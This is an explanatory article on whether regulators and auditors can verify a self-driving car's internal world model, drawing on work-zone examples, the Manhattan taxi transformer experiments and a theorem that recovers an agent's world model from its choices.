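# Can regulators or auditors verify that a self-driving car has a reasonable internal model of the world?

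## What a reasonable model of the world is, and what an outsider can see of it

A self-driving car has hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, that perform the whole driving task without a person supervising. Many ordinary cars have a driver-assistance system instead, which steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. Both systems act on a continually updated estimate of the car's surroundings: where the road goes, what is on it, what a parked van may hide, and how all of this will change over the next few seconds. That estimate, with the software that projects it forward, is the car's world model. Engineers used to write most of it by hand. Much of it is now in neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of unlabelled numerical settings that a training process adjusts on recorded examples.

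Regulators and auditors have reason to care about a car's model of the world as well as its driving. Nobody can test a car on every road in every condition, and the model largely determines what the car does in situations that weren't tested. But an outsider usually sees only the driving, some recorded data and the manufacturer's documents.

### A closed lane that looks open

Suppose a street has two lanes in the same direction and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, and a crew has closed the right lane to repair a pipe some way ahead. The dashed line between the lanes is still on the asphalt, the car's stored map has both lanes open, and the surface of the right lane looks fine. The only evidence of the closure is a set of cones, which run diagonally across the right lane where the closure begins and then straight along the dashed line. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) rulebook,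 *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), advises that the spacing in feet should not exceed the speed limit in miles per hour for the diagonal row, or twice that number for the straight row. On this street, the recommended maximums are 35 feet for the diagonal row and 70 feet for the straight row, which is enough room for four cars nose to tail.

So a driver who turns in from a side street halfway along sees two empty lanes and an occasional cone, but not the diagonal row. In 2021, a car from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, failed to handle such a closure. *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, a blog post about the incident, likewise says the cones made the closure clear only at the intersections.

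To act well there, a driver has to see the cones as a single line. Software that treats them as separate obstacles will find a 70-foot gap and can steer through it without hitting anything. The driver also has to work out which side of the line is closed, since a cone on a lane line looks much the same from either lane. A digger, a worker or the movement of other traffic may make this clear. Finally, the driver has to follow the cones over the painted lines and the map. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of driving situations from different countries, includes a case where both cones and old lane markings are visible, and the expected response is to give priority to the temporary markings. Its American version adds a flagger, whose instructions the driver must obey.

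A driver also has to keep in mind the worker who has just walked behind the digger and will soon walk out again. Merging requires prediction too. If the car moves left now, the van behind has room to slow down, but if the car waits until the last cone, it must stop dead or push in. A driver who still cannot tell which lane is closed slows down and looks for more evidence.

Work zones remain hard for self-driving vehicles because cones and barrels change where a vehicle can drive, so the assumptions of routine driving fail (*WorkDrive*, 2026). *WZPlanner* (2026) calls safe navigation in work zones an open problem, partly because workers and construction vehicles appear in unusual positions. An up-to-date map helps a great deal. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, reports that once its map includes a work zone, the drive is just like regular driving with more features to track. However,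 this is a company's account of its own product, and any vehicle that reaches a work zone before it is mapped still faces the difficulty. Waymo addresses this by treating the map as a "prior", an initial estimate that counts as one input alongside the sensors, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

According to a comment under the 2021 blog post, the map was correct, and the software had detected the cones and located them correctly. The software had also flagged that it could not interpret them and requested advice from a person working remotely, who by Waymo's account gave the wrong instruction. A car can therefore locate a cone correctly without representing what it means for the drive.

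### A working definition

"Reasonable" needs pinning down. The definition here is this reference's own, drawn from the scene above and not from any regulation. A car's world model is reasonable if it

1. represents what matters for the drive (the closure, and not merely some orange objects);
2. keeps track of things that pass out of sight (the worker behind the digger);
3. predicts what follows from the car's own actions (merging now, merging late);
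4. registers when it is unsure (which lane?).

The standard depends on the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which a system is approved. A model can fall well short of perfection and still meet the standard, for example without representing what the digger is for.

These four parts line up fairly well with the components of a learned world model that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes. At each moment $t$, the sensors produce an observation $x_t$. An encoder compresses it into a short list of numbers, $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, which should keep only what the task needs. A running memory, $h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, accumulates what came before, including the car's own last action $a_{t-1}$. A dynamics model then estimates the compressed state from memory alone, $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$. Repeating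 that last step with different actions produces a set of imagined futures, such as one for merging now and one for merging late. Because each estimate is drawn from a probability distribution, the same action can yield several futures, and their spread can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

The equations don't guarantee that the memory holds the worker, or that the spread widens when it should. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), warns that such imagined futures can be miscalibrated in rare cases, which are the ones that worry a regulator. Many networks also lack a separate dynamics model that anyone could run forward. Oh calls their world models implicit, meaning that whatever predictive structure they have is spread through the learned representation.

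The term "world model" has more than one meaning, which causes confusion. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, sort work on world models into simulation, planning, generation of training data and reasoning. Waymo (2026) announced the "Waymo World Model", a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar scenes for training and testing the driving software (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Below, "world model" means the one inside the car.

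### From lists of objects to a single network

How much of the model a person with access could read depends on the design. In a modular design, separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its results to the next in a fixed format. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in the early systems a programmer chose that format, and the entry for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. The stored map adds lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits. In an example from Waymo (2020), the map contains a stop sign on a side road, the sensors measure a car on that road going too fast to stop, and the software can respond before the car reaches the junction.

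An engineer can open such a list and check whether the cones are in it. But if the format has fields for a cone and its position and none for "this row shuts the lane on its right", the planner will never receive that information, even if the perception program works perfectly. Guan and colleagues argue more generally that these hand-offs are brittle and discard information from the original sensor data.

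An end-to-end system replaces the separate modules and their hand-offs with one learned network that turns sensor data into a driving path, with few or no intermediate results that a person can read. Tesla and the British company Wayve have moved toward this design. In a talk quoted by Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the explicit modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but said that codifying human values had proved really difficult. An end-to-end network may represent a lane closure as a pattern across thousands of numbers. It may also have no representation of the closure and have learned only how human drivers tend to move when there is orange in the picture. Guan and colleagues describe a known version of this problem, in which a jointly trained network can rely on the car's own speed or the planned route and make too little use of the camera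 data.

Most current designs fall between these two extremes. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" strictly describes a way of training, in which errors in the final driving decision adjust every part of the system, and that a system with modules can be trained that way too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines the two. Its components pass rich information to each other as learned lists of numbers, but the system also produces readable objects, attributes and road elements, and a separate layer checks each proposed path. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's engineers can test whether the sensor module finds everything in a scene whose contents they know.

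Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to meet would also favour Waymo, which has the longest record. Regardless of who benefits, somebody can test whether a module with a stated job does that job.

Guan and colleagues also distinguish readable outputs that exist only during training, where they help the network learn, from those the network still produces when the car drives. A developer's display of boxed pedestrians could come from either kind, but an investigator could recover only the second kind after a bad decision on the road.

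### Behaviour, records, network

Outsiders differ in how far in they can get, and three levels of access are worth keeping apart.

Almost anyone can observe a self-driving car's behaviour. A regulator can run a behavioural test, which is any test based only on what the car does, on a track, on the road or in simulation. A passer-by can also film the car's behaviour with a phone. But it is easier to tell from behaviour that something went wrong than to tell what went wrong. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The recall text reproduced in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* listed a failure to recognise the work zone "and/or" a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards, which an observer in the next lane could not tell apart.

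An outsider may also see records of what the car detected, predicted and decided, and documents such as design descriptions, test reports and safety arguments. Crash investigators and approval authorities can usually get some of this, either by legal power or because the maker wants an approval, and a hired auditor gets what the contract allows. How useful the records are depends heavily on the car's design. A modular car may have stored an entry for every cone, while an end-to-end car may have stored the video and the path it took, with no readable record of the steps between them.

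Companies often already have a readable picture of the car's model for their own use. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote staff answering questions from the driving software. For example, when cones are arranged oddly, the software may ask which lane they are meant to close. To answer, the staff member can watch and rewind live camera feeds and look at a 3D drawing of what the car perceives. An investigator would be very interested in that display.

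The deepest level of access is to the network itself, including its parameters, its internal activity, and the ability to run it on inputs of one's choice. Usually only the manufacturer has this. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for more than twenty years, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that trade secrets need not prevent independent checks. In aviation, engineering representatives work inside the manufacturers and sign non-disclosure agreements. But someone who gets access to a trained network finds what Koopman describes as statistical numbers, and still needs a way to interpret them.

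### Why a short test works for people

Most countries let a person drive after a short exam, so it seems natural to require one for self-driving cars. People regularly propose this, and Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reported one expert's case for it. As of 2019 there was no licence exam for automated vehicles, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*, and California asked manufacturers only to certify that they had run their own tests and were satisfied with the results.

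A road test takes perhaps half an hour and covers parking, signalling and a few junctions. It works because the examiner already knows so much about the candidate. The candidate can see, with glasses if necessary, and has spent sixteen years or more among people and solid objects, so they know that a worker who walks behind a digger still exists. Examiners don't check this because they don't need to. The test only has to establish that a person who already has a reasonable model of the world can also handle a car.

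Koopman has made this argument since 2016. In *A Driver Test For Self-Driving Cars Isn't Enough* (2018), he wrote that a driving licence depends on passing the test and "being 16". A twelve-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every rule still can't get one, because society also wants drivers mature enough to notice that something is off, get the car to a safe state and improvise. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), he adds that the birth certificate is an important part of the examination, though people don't think of it as a test. It is a proxy for the ability to cope with ambiguity and to grow cautious when a situation turns unpredictable. Koopman knows of no agreed way to measure the equivalent in a self-driving car, so he proposes relying on evidence of rigorous engineering instead, and notes that nobody certifies an aeroplane by flying it around to see whether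 it crashes.

Koopman also held that machine learning is notoriously bad at detecting situations it can't handle. That claim deserves somewhat less weight now, since Waymo's cars do send questions when traffic cones are ambiguous. But a count of those questions can't show how often the cars should have sent one and didn't.

Testing a self-driving car doesn't have to stop after half an hour. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles on the road, and tens of billions in simulation. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles, so the road mileage alone equals more than three hundred driving lifetimes. Unlike a person's driving record, this one applies to every car with the same software. It is therefore stronger evidence than a half-hour test alone.

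Waymo's driving record does less to replace the birth certificate. The company keeps retraining its models, so the software on the road today has driven only a fraction of the recorded miles. Those miles also come only from the places where Waymo operates. A developer of autonomous shuttles pointed out in Scientific American that people have driven cars trillions of miles a year for decades, a scale of testing that no new machine can match. Waymo concedes that finding every rare case on the road is impossible, which is why it simulates so much.

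### Agreement on every test

Test results cannot logically settle how a driving program will behave in untested situations, though more miles reduce the uncertainty. Suppose two programs, $f$ and $g$, do the same thing in every one of a finite set of test situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, so that $f(s_i) = g(s_i)$ for every $i$. In a situation $s^*$ outside the set, $f$ may still stop where $g$ drives on. An examiner who has only the test results cannot tell which program is in the car, let alone what model of the world it uses.

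Suppose one program treats a lane as closed when cones run along its edge, and another does so when it detects a flashing arrow board. If every closure on the test track has both cones and a board, the two programs will get the same perfect score. But if a road crew later puts out cones without a board, only the first program will treat the lane as closed.

Koopman gives an example in IEEE Spectrum of a car learning to avoid pedestrians while people in orange safety shirts stand around. The network may learn to recognize people by their arms and legs or by their orange shirts. According to the same article, Google researchers found a network that could identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached. Shared biology and upbringing rule out most such oddities in human candidates before the test begins, but the tester has to rule them out one at a time in a learned network.

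A tester learns more from a failure than from a success here. If the car drives through the cones once, the tester can rule out every candidate program that would have stopped, whereas another hundred clean passes on the same track rule out almost none. Tests are therefore more useful when the candidates would behave differently on them. Guan and colleagues cite a benchmark called Fail2Drive, which tests driving networks under paired changes of conditions. Strong networks can get sharply worse under these changes without it being visible in their overall driving scores. A tester can check whether the arrow board affects the car's driving by removing it and running the closure again, but only if they think of the arrow board as a possible factor.

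## The New York taxi experiment: good directions from an incoherent map

To assess a network's model of the world, a tester needs a correct model to compare it with. Nobody can write out a complete model of a real road, but a street map comes close because it determines every legal route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan and tested whether the networks had recovered the map.

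These networks are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, and they learn to predict the next item in a sequence. They don't drive or process images. Each sequence contains a starting junction, a destination, one compass direction for each move to the next junction, and a marker for the end of the ride. The training data never includes the map itself, which has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets between them.

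### Three kinds of route

Public taxi records from early 2014 supplied the pickup and drop-off points. The records don't include the route in between, so the researchers generated routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set:

- *Shortest routes* follow the shortest path from pickup to drop-off (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy routes* do the same on maps where random delays, standing in for traffic, lengthen the streets (31 million).
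- *Random walks* start at a random junction and wander for 3 to 100 moves, with a random legal direction each time (91 million).

All three networks did well on ordinary tests. For pairs of starts and destinations that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal from beginning to end, and 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible. Each network's top choice for the next move was legal almost 100% of the time. A probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, correctly identified the taxi's current junction in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network, 92% for the noisy-route network and 99% for the random-walk network.

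An examiner with only these results would probably have passed all three.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the map if its next-move predictions are right after every possible route. But a network whose predictions are almost always right can still be far from recovering it. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with room is a legal move. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

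The researchers therefore needed tests that cover more than the next move. They devised two, which are easiest to follow on a very small map.

Suppose a street runs west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A taxi can go one junction east or west at a time and can turn round anywhere, but it can't leave the street. From A, the route "east, east, west" takes the taxi to C and back to B. The route "east, west, east" takes it to B, back to A and back to B. Both routes end at B, so the same onward routes are legal after each. A network that allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second is treating B as two different places.

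The *compression* measure looks for this error:

1. Pick a junction and a destination at random, and find two different routes of the same length to that junction.
2. Let the network continue the first route 30 times, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check every continuation against the second route. If the probability of any move falls to 1% or less there, the pair fails.

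The score is the average over many such pairs, and a network with the true map scores 1.

The *distinction* measure tests for the opposite error, treating two different places as one. At both B and C the taxi can go east or west, so a single move can't tell them apart. Two moves can, because "east, east" is legal from B but runs off the end of the street from C. For a pair of different places, the researchers compare the continuations that really separate them with those the network treats as separating them. Recall is the share of the real ones that the network gets right. Precision is the share of the network's that are real.

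Behind both measures is a theorem about finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state each move leads to, as the four-junction street does. Write $L(q)$ for the set of all legal continuations from state $q$. Two routes to the same state obviously share the same set. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, covers different states. In a machine with no redundant states,

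$$q_1 \neq q_2 \;\Rightarrow\; L(q_1) \neq L(q_2).$$

For any two different places, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, although it may be long. In principle, a tester can therefore check a network's map without looking inside the network. In practice, the tester has to sample, because the Manhattan data has about 21 million states. Each state is a junction paired with a destination, since stopping is legal only at the destination.

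### What the two measures found

| Network | First-choice move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy routes | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on sensible routes did badly on every test except the ordinary one. The network trained on random walks could tell places apart but failed half of the same-place comparisons.

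The variety of its routes probably helped the random-walk network more than the amount of data did. The noisy-route network was the same size and went through its smaller dataset five times, so it trained on more moves in total, yet it scored 0.05. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa makes the same point about the board game Othello, where two computers playing at random would show a learner even the bad moves that champions avoid. The Othello results are consistent with this, since a network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. The high score also helps check the measure by showing that a trained network can pass.

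The result for the random-walk network depends a good deal on the choice of a 1% threshold. At 10%, its compression score drops to 0.16. At 0.01%, it scores 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both parts of distinction, close to what a coherent map would score. Vafa and colleagues consider their conclusions stable across thresholds. That is convincing for the other two networks, which score poorly on distinction at every threshold, but less so for this one.

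### Streets that cannot exist

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of junctions, then fed the routes to an algorithm that adds streets one at a time. The algorithm uses a real street wherever it can. When a route makes an illegal move, the algorithm invents a street, choosing the one that keeps the rest of the route legal for as long as possible. Invented streets can't be longer than a set limit, and no junction can have two streets in the same direction.

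Even with this generous treatment, the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. In the version with at most four streets per junction and a half-mile limit, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto any map.

The researchers tested whether a network with a perfect map could have produced the incoherent one through occasional random errors. They took routes from the true map and relabelled moves at random, with as many errors as the network made. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the network's was. This rules out random errors as the explanation, but not systematic errors by a network with a good map.

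### Forced detours

A bad map would matter little if the directions stayed good, so the researchers tested each network's directions with detours. At every move, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network then had to continue from the taxi's new position. The destination always remained reachable. The table gives the share of rides that stayed legal and arrived.

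| Network | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A harsher version of the test forced the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The shortest-route network fell to 66% when these detours replaced 1% of its moves. The random-walk network was still at 93% when half of its moves were replaced, but dropped to 51% when three quarters were.

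A shortest route in this data averages just under 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a diversion at each move affects only about a third of rides. In the 1% column, the shortest-route network failed on about a third of its rides, which suggests that a single diversion was usually enough to make it fail.

A regulator who drew test trips from the same source as the training data would have seen the first column and nothing else.

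### Retraining as a test

Compression and distinction test a network only on the task it learned. A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines how a network learns a new task from very few examples. Any learner must guess beyond its examples, and its tendency to guess one way rather than another is its inductive bias. If a network has organised its knowledge around a map, its guesses on a new task should follow that map.

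To run an inductive-bias probe on the four-junction street, a tester would label each junction 0 or 1 at random. The tester would briefly retrain the network on a few routes to predict the label of the junction where each one ends, then have it label new routes. The procedure would be repeated with fresh junction labels. In each round, a network that uses the map will give the same label to every route that ends at B. Over many rounds, it will give different labels to B and C about as often as expected by chance.

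Vafa and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on a line of five positions. A transformer whose first-choice moves were always legal scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On Othello, retrained networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal next moves were the same as on the real board. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as their original task required.

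In the best-known result, the researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then retrained it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted the transformer's answers and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the answers of a simple predictor that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

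*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later paper, suggests that the result depends on how the network is set up. It reports that a transformer limited to the last two positions learns a Newtonian model, based on forces, while one that can use the last hundred learns a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the orbit. Kepler's ellipses also predict a planet's position well, so a network can fail a test for one world model because it has learned another. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester must specify in advance which world model to look for. The method also requires retraining the network, and few manufacturers would give an outside auditor a copy for that.

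### A good map and a lost taxi

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) returned to the taxi data and trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because its performance was still improving after the first. Its compression score was 0.65, up from 0.50 in the original experiment. With random detours at three quarters of its moves, it completed 85% of rides legally, up from 74%. When they also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95%. Some of the incoherence therefore came from stopping the training early. All their networks scored 100% on single moves, so that test would not have shown the improvement.

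Other changes to the training objective have had mixed results. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a network to predict several moves at once improves compression on this benchmark, but Teoh and colleagues measured no gain (0.64 against 0.65).

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) pose the most serious challenge in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded that it has a good map after all. They found a pattern of activity for each junction, and for 99.6% of junctions they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's location correctly at least nine times out of ten. When they replaced the current junction's pattern with another junction's, the network's next move was right for the new junction in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they used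 a random junction's pattern. The results for streets were weaker. When they inserted a junction's pattern and added a move, the pattern for the correct next junction grew more than any other junction's for 77% of streets.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of its position on this map. The patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another junction can take over. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that junction but illegal where the taxi really is. These systematic errors, which the earlier control couldn't exclude, happen mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides are very rare in the training data and much more common in the map-drawing test.

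Their analysis also casts doubt on what the compression score measures. For all 146 pairs of routes to the same junction, they could read the correct junction from the network's activity after each route, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away but kept the same two routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. For this network, a low score seems mainly to reflect problems later in the ride.

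Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These results support their explanation, though a score of 0.69 leaves a fair amount unexplained.

In the other two networks, only 13% and 17% of junctions could be read reliably, and few of the streets. Although all three networks gave good directions and produced impossible maps, one represented most of Manhattan internally and the other two represented very little of it.

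### What carries over to cars

A taxi network has to work out its position from the starting junction and a list of moves, without street signs or camera images that could reveal a mistake. A car constantly receives new sensor readings that can correct errors in its estimated position, much as Beckmann and colleagues did by hand. The detour percentages therefore can't predict how often a real car would fail at a road closure. Manhattan's street plan is also far simpler than a real road, with a finite number of states and no other drivers. Vafa and colleagues name this simplicity as the main limitation of their 2024 work.

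But sensors correct some parts of a world model better than others. They show the car where it is, but not the worker behind the digger or what the van behind will do if the car merges late. If the software is wrong about the worker, the sensors can't correct it until the worker steps out, when it may be too late to brake. Sensors also help only if the network uses their data enough, and Guan and colleagues warn that it may not.

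Good performance on trips like those that fill the training data is still weak evidence of a coherent model, and a tester learns more by pushing the system off its preferred path. This matters most for networks that learn mainly by imitating competent drivers, because recordings of those drivers, like the shortest routes in the taxi experiment, contain few examples of recovering from a bad position. Developers can add such examples in simulation, and an auditor could reasonably ask how many and what kinds they added.

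The two measures also suggest tests that an auditor could run in a simulator. To test compression, the car would reach the same lane closure after different journeys and should handle it the same way each time. To test distinction, it would meet two closures that look identical for the first few seconds, with cones along the same painted line, until a digger shows that the right lane is closed in one and the left lane in the other. The difficulty is that someone has to specify which differences in the car's history should matter. On the taxi map, two routes to the same junction with the same destination are equivalent by definition, but on a road, a car that saw the worker walk behind the digger ought to drive more cautiously than a car that arrived a moment later, even though both are now in the same place with the same view.

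Neither test would show why a car fails. Regulators may not need to know the cause to decide whether to let the car drive, but it matters more when the manufacturer proposes a repair. Software that has never learned what a row of cones means needs a different fix from software that has learned it but sometimes fails to apply it.

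## A theorem that recovers an agent's world model from its choices

The tests on the taxi networks needed a map that the researchers already had. It would be more useful to infer the map from a system's choices. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent (a program that picks actions to reach a goal) that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals. The method uses only the agent's choices, so in principle it would work on a network whose contents the maker keeps secret. This is the strongest argument that behaviour can reveal a world model, but its conditions are demanding.

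### The conditions and the guarantee

Take the closed lane again. A car has stopped at the last cone with its indicator on. If it edges left, the next driver may let it in or may drive past. The theorem describes such a world in the following terms:

- A *state*, $s$, is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as the car waiting at the last cone.
- A *transition probability*, $P_{ss'}(a)$, is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here it is the chance that the driver lets the car in when it edges left. The full set of these probabilities is what the theorem means by a world model.
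- A *goal* is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its *depth*, $d$, is the number of steps in the longest list.
- *Regret*, $\delta$, is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable success. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with a regret of 0.2 reaches it at least 40% of the time.

The world must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities must stay fixed over time and depend only on the current state and action, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and must be deterministic, so that the same history and goal always produce the same action. Its regret must be at most $\delta$ on *every* goal up to depth $d$, from any starting state.

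Under these conditions, a tester can use the agent's choices to compute an estimate $\hat{p}$ of any transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error shrinks slowly as the goals get longer, and halving it takes goals about four times as long. A regret of 0.5 raises the limit on the error by only about 40% compared with a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues derive a better rate for small regret and long goals, with one part of the error proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ and the other to $1/d$.

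### Twenty attempts to merge

The tester extracts a probability by offering the agent a series of bets. Imagine that the car will try to merge $n$ times, returning to the same cone after each attempt. The tester then does the following:

1. Offer a choice between two goals, "the driver lets you in at most $k$ times" and "the driver lets you in more than $k$ times".
2. Tie each goal to a different first action. The car might have to flash its headlights to go for "at most" and sound its horn to go for "more than".
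3. Start at $k = 0$ and raise $k$ until the agent first chooses "at most $k$". Call this value $k^*$.
4. Estimate the probability as $\hat{p} = k^*/n$.

The tester only needs to see the car's first action, so the car never has to make the $n$ attempts. The goals still have a depth of $2n+1$, because each attempt takes two steps (getting into position and seeing the outcome) and the opening signal adds one more.

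If $X$ is the number of successful merges, the chance of winning the first bet is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{n}{r}\, p^r (1-p)^{n-r}.$$

Raising $k$ makes "at most $k$" easier to achieve and "more than $k$" harder. A perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first when the first becomes more likely, which happens when $k$ is close to the average number of successes, $np$.

Suppose the true probability is 0.35 and the tester asks about 20 attempts.

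| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | at most 8 |

The agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. Its accuracy is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38 would produce the same switch. The theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.11. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the tester would have to use a goal covering 2,275 attempts, which is more than 4,500 steps deep.

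An imperfect agent can choose the worse bet only when the two bets have similar chances of winning. If it chooses "at most $k$", its limited regret implies that $P(X \le k) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(X > k)$. If it chooses "more than $k$", the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. In this example, an agent with a regret of 0.2 still has to switch at 7, because "more than 7" wins only 40% of the time and the agent needs a bet that wins at least 48% of the time (80% of 60%). With a regret of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The proof uses this limit on the agent's errors to derive the bound above.

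The test needs much longer goals to measure the probability of rare events. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand. A perfect agent choosing between "never in 20 attempts" and "at least once in 20 attempts" will choose "never" and win 98% of the time. It would make the same choice if the outcome were impossible, so the tester would record a probability of zero in both cases. The agent's choice only differs between the two cases once the goal reaches 693 attempts, when "at least once" becomes the better bet for the one-in-a-thousand outcome. Safety regulators care most about rare events of this kind, such as a worker stepping out from behind a digger into the path of a car.

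### Experiments on agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in small random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw and planned with it. The extraction program had no access to that model. It used simpler bets, each between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures.

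With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. Raising the depth to 600 reduced these errors to 0.155 and 0.031. Nearly all of the improvement came by depth 50, and most of the remaining error is probably in the agents' own world models, since they had seen too little of the world to estimate its probabilities more accurately.

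Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on regret. The extraction worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. But these agents were designed to plan with an explicit model. The experiment shows that the bets can recover such a model from outside the agent, but not that they would work on an end-to-end driving network, which may have no explicit model.

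### One step ahead

The same paper proves that the method cannot work on agents that pursue only immediate goals, which require the agent to reach one of a set of target states with its next action. An agent can be perfect at all such goals while its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

This is because the agent only has to identify the best action. A car whose goal is to be in the left lane a second from now must determine whether edging left is more likely to get it there than waiting, but it doesn't need to determine whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. The proof uses an extreme case, a world where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Longer goals force the agent to compare combinations of chances, and the result depends on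 how large those chances are.

Similarly, the taxi networks in practice chose nearly perfect next moves but had incoherent maps. Much of what a behavioural test of a car records is also good immediate choices, such as keeping to the lane or stopping for an obstacle. The theorem gives testers a reason to prefer tasks where the benefit of an early choice appears only several steps later.

### The true world and the agent's version of it

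An auditor mainly wants to find where a car's model is wrong. The theorem is hard to use for this because its conditions already rule out large mistakes. An agent with low regret on every goal must have an accurate model, so the extracted probabilities are close to the true ones. If the agent doesn't perform that well, the guarantee no longer holds.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant that suits an auditor better. It assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, even if that model is false. The auditor can then use the same bets to recover that model, with the same bound on the error. Suppose a car's choices switch at 14 out of 20 in a place where drivers let cars in only 35% of the time. The auditor would conclude that the car expects other drivers to give way 70% of the time, twice as often as they do.

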